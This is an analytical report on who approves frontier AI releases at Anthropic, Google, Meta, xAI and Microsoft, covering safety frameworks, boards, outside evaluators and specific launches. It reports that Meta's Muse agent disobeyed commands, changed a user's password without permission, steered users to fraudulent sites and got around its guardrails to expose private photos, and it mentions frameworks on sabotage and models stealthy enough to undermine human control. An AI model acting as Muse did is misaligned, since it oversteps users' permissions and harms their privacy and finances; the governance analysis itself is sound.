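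### Dropping the pause pledge

Before version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 required either that a model be far enough from a dangerous capability threshold or that the company have stronger safeguards ready. If Anthropic needed those safeguards but could not put them in place immediately, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

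The pledge always had an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

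Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before going ahead. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to copy it but need not delay.

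If Anthropic built a highly capable model while two competitors, one careful and one careless, were a few months behind, neither promise would apply. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not every competitor would have strong safeguards. This is probably the most likely situation in a close race, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning, and if it argued that its contribution to the danger was small, the board and the trust would have to approve.

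The company's main reason for the change is that one developer cannot keep the world safe by pausing alone. It argues that if careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. It also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

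Anthropic's updates support that second argument. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A critic could see this as raising the threshold just before a model reached it. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though the old rules would have required some form of this report only after the model crossed the threshold.

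Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, such a release would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that disclosing high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The old policy's strongest security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

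Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would abandon under pressure. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports explain decisions that other developers leave unexplained. Their view seems broadly right, but it supports changing the pledge more than it supports the replacement. Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval for models above a certain capability level, which would add little burden and would not depend on competitors, but Version 3.4 does not include this requirement.

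They also complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". After their post, Anthropic gave the trust new powers over outside review, which partly address that complaint.

Anthropic does not report a vote on version 3.0. Under the policy's amendment rule, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, so the board presumably approved this version. The trustees' advice is not public, but it would be worth knowing because this was probably the most important safety decision on which Anthropic had to consult them.

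### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause voluntarily whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it soon did so. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, describes how the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which it trains models, for several weeks.

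It is unclear who made these decisions. Management could have made them alone, because the RSO approves decisions about development and the policy does not require a board vote on stopping work. The directors may have been informed or consulted, but there is no clear public record of a decision by the board, its safety and risk committee or the trust.

The pauses show that Anthropic will interrupt some work without a binding pledge. They are weaker evidence that it would hold back a finished model, because doing so would lose it customers as well as time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September, the day after the post.

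### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee has only two members, Narasimhan of Novartis and Liddell, according to The Standard. Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board, according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic says Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before becoming deputy White House chief of staff.

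Both committee members have run large organisations, and the one who heads a drug company has had to wait for a regulator's approval before selling a product. But neither is an AI researcher, so they would need help to challenge a technical claim from staff. The committee also has only two members, so any disagreement leaves it tied.

It is unclear whether the committee has any say over releases. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives powers to the board as a whole and does not mention the committee. Because the board can overrule management, it could delegate the right to delay a release to these two directors, but the committee's charter would have to show that delegation. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee has no publicly known power to halt a release.

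### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model can help with making known chemical and biological weapons but does not reach the threshold for novel ones. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable 5.1.

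The model also matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5.1 in AI research, but was far from able to replace the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development. To assess the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions, the company relied on its August Risk Report and kept the overall rating of "low".

In tests as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) instead emphasises that the model had the best score so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Both can be true, because a model may rarely misbehave on its own initiative and still help a malicious user. Somebody had to judge that the production safeguards made up for the lower refusal rate.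 Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and accepted that its filters would block more harmless requests.

The launch post names two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) wanted to learn whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had access to the model through Anthropic's API for 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

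Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. That may be accurate, but METR called its evaluation preliminary, did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR could inspect the model for two weeks and withhold its name from a summary it disagreed with, but it had no power to delay the launch.

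In the card's summary, Anthropic explains why it considers the model safe enough to deploy but does not name the people who approved it. The policy makes the RSO responsible for approving such decisions, and the chief executive shares final authority over the underlying risk assessment. Neither the board nor the trust had to vote. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the RSO had reservations, whether Narasimhan and Liddell saw the refusal results before launch, or whether anyone argued for waiting.

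## Google: launch review and the safety councils

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. No charity or trust appoints Alphabet's directors, so Google has no counterpart to the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Four internal bodies review its models and research. Google has explained each body's purpose but has published little about who sits on them.

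### The four bodies

| Body | Publicly known members | Task | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | None | Reviews new models | Approves releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Two co-chairs, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Its decisions "inform" releases |
| AGI Safety Council | Its leader, Shane Legg | Studies extreme risks from future systems | Recommends safety measures |
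| AGI Futures Council | Unnamed Google executives and Alphabet directors | Considers long-term opportunities and risks | Advises Alphabet's board and management |

Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Google does not appear to have published the size or voting rules of any of the four bodies.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), the Launch Review forum sits within Google DeepMind and "approves model releases". The forum reviews only models. Products that use them, such as an agent that browses the web in Chrome, go through separate risk reviews and forums.

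On paper, the forum is stronger than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The forum can block any model that needs its approval. But Google has not said whether the head of DeepMind or Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a member of the forum or can overrule it. If the forum consists of the executives responsible for releasing Gemini on time, its approval is management's own decision.

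The Responsibility and Safety Council gets involved earlier. According to Google's (2025) report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the council first reads ethics and safety assessments of a model's new capabilities and gives the developers guidance while they can still change the model. Later it reviews test data on the model's performance. Google wrote that the council's decisions then "inform releases", which could mean that the forum needs the council's agreement or only that it reads the council's opinion.

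In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described the council as an internal review group co-chaired by Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and King, its vice president for responsibility. Ibrahim's job includes making the laboratory run smoothly, so at least one chair has operational reasons to want a launch to go ahead.

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the council analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The council also works with the Responsibility and Safety Council to evaluate AGI research. Legg has worried publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, and his seniority probably gives his advice more weight than its formal status suggests. But that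 influence is personal, and a successor might not have it.

Only the AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors. Its topics include technical safety and security, spreading the benefits of AGI, and international standards. It draws its members from the board and management and makes recommendations to both, so some members are presumably also among the people it advises. This could help a warning reach the board quickly. However, the council does not review individual launches, and there is no sign that it can delay them, a power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

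The Futures Council may include directors who are independent of management. They would be the closest thing to outsiders on any of the four bodies. Outside shareholders can submit proposals to Alphabet's annual meeting but have no known way to submit questions to the council.

### Who acts when a model becomes dangerous

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, sets out the current rules. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts four editions in 23 months and reports that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September.

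The framework has five "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Three concern misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the higher of these if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added two lower "tracked" levels, one for help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, and the other for models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control.

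Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level for cyberattacks so that a model does not reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. If tests show that a new Gemini model has crossed the alert threshold, staff analyse the danger, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, they build safeguards, try to break them, and write a safety case arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

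Google does not name this governance function in the framework. The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate because it approves releases. However, Google's 2025 report calls the Responsibility and Safety Council DeepMind's "governance body", so the decision could belong to the council or to both bodies. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions escalation procedures without explaining them.

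*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, welcomes the new tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but criticizes Google for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute similarly finds that frameworks across the industry sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

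Anthropic names the roles that approve its Risk Reports, and a new person can fill a role without a change to the policy. Google might prefer a general term because it reorganises often and would otherwise have to revise the framework each time, but that is a weak reason for leaving out the decision-maker.

The framework also lets Google consider competitors' models. If another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger. OpenAI and Anthropic attach conditions to similar reasoning, but Google's framework doesn't require a public announcement or more senior approval. The public might therefore never learn that a competitor's weak safeguards had affected the decision.

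Google's rules for internal use are better. Under the misuse levels, staff may use a model without the safeguards required for customers' versions. But once a model reaches a critical level for AI research, or the tracked level for stealth, the governance function must also approve "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. This addresses some of the dangers of internal use that Kwon and Casper described.

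Training is less restricted. Google can continue to develop a model at any of these levels before its deployment safeguards are finished, as long as it considers the model secure enough against theft and tampering. The framework recommends a security level for each critical level, but Google may decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better.

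### When outsiders get involved

Outside experts can advise Google or inspect a model when Google invites them. No event in the framework automatically triggers an outside review, and Google does not specify what the reviewers would see. The GovAI post contrasts this with Anthropic's commitment to outside review of some Risk Reports, which applies under narrow but published conditions.

Governments have a slightly clearer role. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. The information may include test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk.

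Google decides whether a risk is unmitigated. If its governance function accepts the safety case, Google would presumably consider the risk mitigated and have nothing to report under this clause. A government would therefore be likely to hear about a model that Google thinks is unsafe, but not about one that Google wrongly thinks is safe. The second kind is more likely to reach the public, and an outside opinion on it would be more useful. The framework itself doesn't require Google to report more, though laws may.

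Two AI safety research nonprofits, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, also advised on the misalignment section of an earlier version of the framework, according to Dragan and colleagues. This gave them some influence over every later model the section covered, though Google was free to ignore their advice and has since rewritten the section.

### Gemini 3

Gemini 3 came out in late 2025, under the previous version of the framework. Google gave early access to organizations including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. It also obtained assessments from three independent evaluators, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google said Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any of its models so far.

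With the launch, Google published a report on how it had tested the model against its critical levels and why it considered the model safe to release. If Google followed the process it described three months later, the Launch Review forum made the release decision. Google's *Progress Report* does not say whether any outside evaluator recommended further safeguards or a delay.

According to Google's earlier description of outside testing, evaluators design their own tests, and their results go to the internal team and to Google's governance groups. For Gemini 1.5, some groups worked on the tests full time and others for one or two days a week. Some probed the model by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests that produced scores.

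Sending the evaluators' results to the governance groups is better than having a product team summarise them, because the groups do not have to rely on developers to pass on a worrying finding. But Google wrote that it reports these results "periodically", so they might arrive after the forum has made its decision. Requiring the results before the launch meeting would fix this with little effort.

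Apollo Research both advised on Google's rules and tested a model under them. This overlap is understandable because few organisations have the expertise to do either. But an evaluator might be slow to criticise a rule it helped to write, so it is useful that Google also brought in others.

### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give access only to a limited group. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report published by Digital Journal, attributed the restriction to safety.

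It is unclear which of Google's bodies made this decision. The Launch Review forum would normally have approved the release. The AGI Futures Council may have discussed a model this important, but nothing public connects the council to the decision. It is also unclear which outsiders, if any, tested the model beforehand, and whether Google published a safety report with the limited release, as it did with Gemini 3.

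The framework allows two explanations. Google may have finished its assessment, found a serious danger and decided that the safeguards were good enough for a few selected users but not for everyone. The governance function considers the scope of a release, among other factors. Alternatively, Google may not have finished the assessment. A footnote allows it to skip the full assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

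Either would be defensible, and a restricted release is safer than a general one. But the first would show that Google had found a problem through its process and acted on it, while the second would mean that the main test was still to come. Google could settle the question by publishing the assessment date and the critical levels Argon had reached.

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for outside review of models by a standards body led by the United States. Laboratories would share their models with it for up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The body would test for cyber and biological threats, and for attempts by a model to get around its safeguards. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but Hassabis suggested that the review could later become mandatory.

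This goes well beyond Google's framework, which sets no minimum period for outside testing. Google could adopt the 30 days for its own models without waiting for the new body. But Google would then lose time to competitors that didn't do the same, which may be why Hassabis wanted a rule for the whole industry.

### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

In August, before Argon's launch, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of the unit and reports to Pichai. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A further delay would therefore have been especially unwelcome when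 Kavukcuoglu took over.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and discussions on a message board. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

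DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some team members feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats.

Google presented the move as part of a wider integration of DeepMind into the company. King offered assurances about it, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian account that draws on reporting by Quartz. Those assurances do not bind future heads of global affairs.

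The move has some merit. The team will no longer report to DeepMind's leaders, and testers who report to the person launching a model have a conflict of interest. The global affairs staff also have good reason to avoid a scandal, because they would have to face the regulators afterwards.

But the division's job is to persuade governments that Google's products deserve favourable treatment. A finding that Gemini helps with biological weapons would embarrass a lobbyist who had just told a senator the company had the problem under control. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett proposed would have avoided both this conflict of interest and the team's previous one.

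Distance from the engineers may be the more practical problem. In April 2024, Google moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. The same reasoning applies to the 90 people, even if not all of them come from those teams. Testers learn about a new capability by talking to the people who trained the model, often before anyone has written it down. If Google was right in 2024, it needs a replacement for those conversations, such as guaranteed early access to every new model.

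The effect on the four bodies is uncertain. If King moved with her team and kept her seat, one of the Responsibility and Safety Council's two chairs now works in the division that lobbies for Google. The Launch Review forum could depend on test results from people who no longer work in the laboratory. Google could answer much of the criticism by confirming that the team's findings go directly to the forum and that global affairs cannot edit them.

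### Earlier outside boards

Google has tried several times to give outsiders a formal role. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders got it to promise an ethics board that would oversee the use of their technology. Google never publicly named the board's members, disclosed any decisions it made, or explained what became of it. The founders later spent years seeking a more independent legal structure for DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

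The most open of these experiments covered only health care. In 2016, DeepMind appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. They could question staff, commission outside audits and publish their criticisms, but they could not stop a project. Their criticisms appeared in two annual reports.

The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it was taking over DeepMind's health team. DeepMind said a panel designed for a British operation no longer suited a global one. This is the clearest precedent for the worry about the responsibility team, because a reorganisation ended the reviewers' role without anyone having to fault their work.

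Google next tried a council for the whole company. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight members from universities, business and public policy. They were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment. Google had chosen the members itself and had not prepared its staff for the choice, so no one defended the council when the dispute began. The council never met, so its failure is little evidence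 of whether such advice would have been useful.

### The 2018 protest and the AI Principles

Employees had more success a year earlier. In April 2018, thousands of them signed a letter asking Pichai to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned. In June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, and days later published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

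The staff had no formal power over the contract, but Google needed them and they were hard to replace. Their protest continued to have influence after the contract ended, because the Responsibility and Safety Council came to judge DeepMind's projects against the principles that followed the protest.

Google removed the list of banned uses from its AI Principles in February 2025. It explained that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead AI development, with companies and governments working together. The principles now focus on projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to a ban, as she could in 2019, and has to persuade her colleagues that the risks are too great, which is much harder when the customer is her own country's military.

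In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology. Axios reported that several employees had said publicly that they resigned over the deal.

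## Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon: who approves a release

Executives approve releases at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has not publicly named anyone who approves its releases. All four companies have published safety frameworks, but none is known to give an outsider the power to delay a model's release.

| Company | Who approves a release | Board oversight | Outside input |
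|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk | The full board oversees compliance, with no committee named for frontier risks | Outside experts "where appropriate" |
| xAI | Nobody named | None named | Possible interviews, surveys and expert panels |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | A committee on environmental, social and public policy | Qualified evaluators, whom staff outside the development team decide to involve |
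| Amazon | Senior executives | None named in the framework | No guaranteed review |

### Meta's Chief AI Officer

Meta published its current rules in April 2026, along with a safety report on a new model called Muse Spark, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The rules cover catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

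Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff usually test a version of the model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate and below. Meta can release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. The risk is critical if merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and Meta must have working safeguards before it develops such a model further.

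Meta is inconsistent about who approves a release. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval in every case. Meta more likely follows the stricter rule, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer.

That officer is Alexandr Wang, who also leads the development of Meta's models. He therefore helps set the risk rating, judges the safeguards and approves the release of a model his own teams built. The director could disagree with him, but Meta does not describe a way for the director to take a disagreement to the board. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but all reports, including any about Wang, go to an internal governance team, the director and Wang himself.

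Meta illustrates what counts as a sufficient safeguard with a test made up of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. A model passes if it refuses or safely answers at least 80% of them, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around its safeguards. So a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half the questions once testers use these tricks. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for more dangerous models, which leaves Wang and the director with a lot of discretion.

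Outside experts help Meta imagine threats and test models when Meta considers it appropriate. Meta accepts that for some threats it has to work with government officials who have the necessary knowledge. It also promises to publish a report with each frontier release, covering what access outside evaluators had and the internal process for recommending the model. If the reports are detailed enough, outsiders could eventually learn more about individual decisions at Meta than at OpenAI or Google.

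Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance". The framework does not assign frontier risks to a committee, although the White House accord of September 2026 calls for such a committee. Meta does have an independent privacy committee, which it had to create under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Only a supermajority of the board can dismiss the committee's members. A regulator can therefore force a company to protect some directors from its chief executive, at least after the company has broken the law.

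The protection was needed because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, can elect every director by himself. He owns about 14% of the shares but has about 61% of the votes, because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each. A director who wanted to stop a release over his objections would risk losing her seat at the next annual meeting.

### The Muse launch

Meta's best-documented release decision in 2026 concerned Muse, an agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user. Meta delayed the agent for several months, but in April it released Muse Spark, the model that later powered the agent.

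The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reconstructs the decision to release the agent, Muse. Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI product, demonstrated Muse to the board in February. By April the company had a version it could have released, according to Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, but it spent months on safety features instead. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites.

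In August, a similar agent from Instinct, a 14-person start-up, became popular. Zuckerberg called in Wang and Friedman and said Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Muse came out on 8 September.

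A Meta spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct was the reason, and cited the delay as evidence of the company's care. Shah said the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. But employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. When one user asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos.

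Both accounts could be true. Muse may have met requirements Meta's executives set and still had faults they knew about, and a competitor's success may have persuaded them to stop looking for more faults. The accounts of the meeting come from anonymous sources, so the motive remains uncertain. The delay is still evidence that Meta will hold back a product it could have sold.

The faults continued after the launch. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) cites internal posts in which staff described receiving messages apparently meant for other people. One employee, who used Muse to check fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances that were not his. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and did not recall giving Muse access to it. A colleague found that Muse had default permission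 to read notifications on Android phones.

Meta's framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not have prevented any of this. The agent's privacy problems fall under a separate risk review that every launch at Meta has to pass. But if the three sources are right, Zuckerberg made the final decision himself, and nothing in the framework would stop him from doing the same with a more dangerous model. There is no public evidence that the board voted on the launch, or that its privacy committee heard about the faults beforehand.

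A week after the launch, Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong reasons to be careful. In a post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that people won't want agents that disobey them and that developers face significant liability for harm. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said Meta's AI laboratory already used them in several areas. He argued that other companies could do the same without waiting for an agreement.

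His argument works best for harms that users notice, and much less well for catastrophic misuse. Someone who receives a stranger's bank balance may well delete the app, although Muse still had more than 10 million downloads by November, according to Reuters. But someone who gets help with a pathogen has no reason to delete it, and liability does little good if the damage exceeds what any company could pay.

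### The Oversight Board

Meta has given outsiders binding power over one kind of decision, whether a particular post stays up. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, consists of about twenty lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians. A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can ask the board to review the company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law.

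The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta must respond publicly, normally within 60 days, but may reject the recommendations. An independent trust pays the board's members with money from Meta, so the company cannot stop a member's salary because it dislikes a ruling. The board still depends on Meta for long-term funding.

The Oversight Board has no authority over the release of AI models. It can rule on a deepfake posted on Instagram, but it cannot delay the release of the model that made the deepfake. A person whose address Muse gave to a stranger could not bring a case either, because there would be no decision about a post to appeal.

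Companies have good reasons not to copy the board directly. A layperson can read a deleted post and judge it, but a release decision depends on confidential test results. Meta can also restore a post, whereas a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But other parts of the board's design would transfer easily. A company could give evaluators the right to submit objections and promise to answer each one in public within 60 days. None of the four companies in this section is known to offer that.

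### xAI inside SpaceX

In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not say who determines this. In a one-paragraph governance section, xAI mentions internal structures and regular legal and compliance reviews. The company also designates "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but does not give them the power to stop a release.

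The 2025 versions of xAI's framework seem to have been more specific about thresholds. xAI promised to outline quantitative thresholds in the August version (xAI, 2025) and again in the December version (xAI, 2025), which it wrote to comply with a California law. The June 2026 version refers to "risk tiers" but gives no figure at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute found that missing thresholds were a problem in several companies' frameworks. Without a number or a named decision-maker, an outsider has almost no way to show that xAI broke its own rule.

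The new version of xAI's policy is better on development because it applies the same test of acceptable risk to developing, selling and using a model. The earlier policy set conditions for halting deployment but not development.

xAI says it might gather evidence from outsiders through interviews, expert panels, surveys and community consultations. It may also restrict a model's full functions to trusted customers and government agencies. It monitors public comments on X, its social network, for signs of incidents, which could help after a release. But the framework does not promise that an independent evaluator will test a model before release.

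xAI's legal form once gave its directors a duty to consider the public. Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which is similar to a Delaware PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. A benefit corporation's duty is hard for outsiders to enforce, so the loss may have changed little in practice, but xAI made the change without announcing it.

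SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. The June framework is in the name of xAI LLC, and limited liability companies do not need a board of directors, so SpaceX's board is the only one that clearly has authority over xAI's management. There is no public evidence that any of its committees reviews Grok models. SpaceX's directors also oversee launches, satellites and government contracts, so they would need a good reason to review a chatbot's test results.

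SpaceX, which owns xAI, has since listed its shares, but public investors cannot outvote Musk. xAI has no known counterpart to Anthropic's trust, so Musk seems to face the fewest formal checks of any leader of a frontier developer.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft develops its own models and also sells OpenAI's. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers its most capable models, as well as other developers' models that it has retrained using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. OpenAI has a separate document with the same title.

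Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous capability during initial training, after each main stage of training, and before deployment. If a model reaches the level of the most capable systems, staff examine it in more depth for five dangers, including help with weapons and loss of control. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the rating to medium or low. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will "pause development and deployment" until it can.

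Under the first version of the framework, from February 2025, staff sent a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, and those officers or their delegates made the final decision. That rule presumably still applies. Microsoft has said that its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees its responsible AI programme. The committee has a broad remit and is not publicly known to have delayed a model.

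At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. This is a sensible rule, because it stops the people who want to launch a model from keeping evaluators away. The evaluators may test the model themselves or only review tests that Microsoft ran. Microsoft decides which, and the two give very different levels of assurance.

Most of Microsoft's reviews concern products. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", over 30% of which involved agents. These totals do not show how often a reviewer stopped or changed a launch.

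Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models before release, according to a Microsoft statement summarised in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in a later product. The review included a search for unexpected capabilities, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*.

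By the time of that statement, one test had already gone ahead without the board's review. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. A Microsoft spokesperson at first disputed that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

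OpenAI's directors learned about the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, according to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found only one approval.

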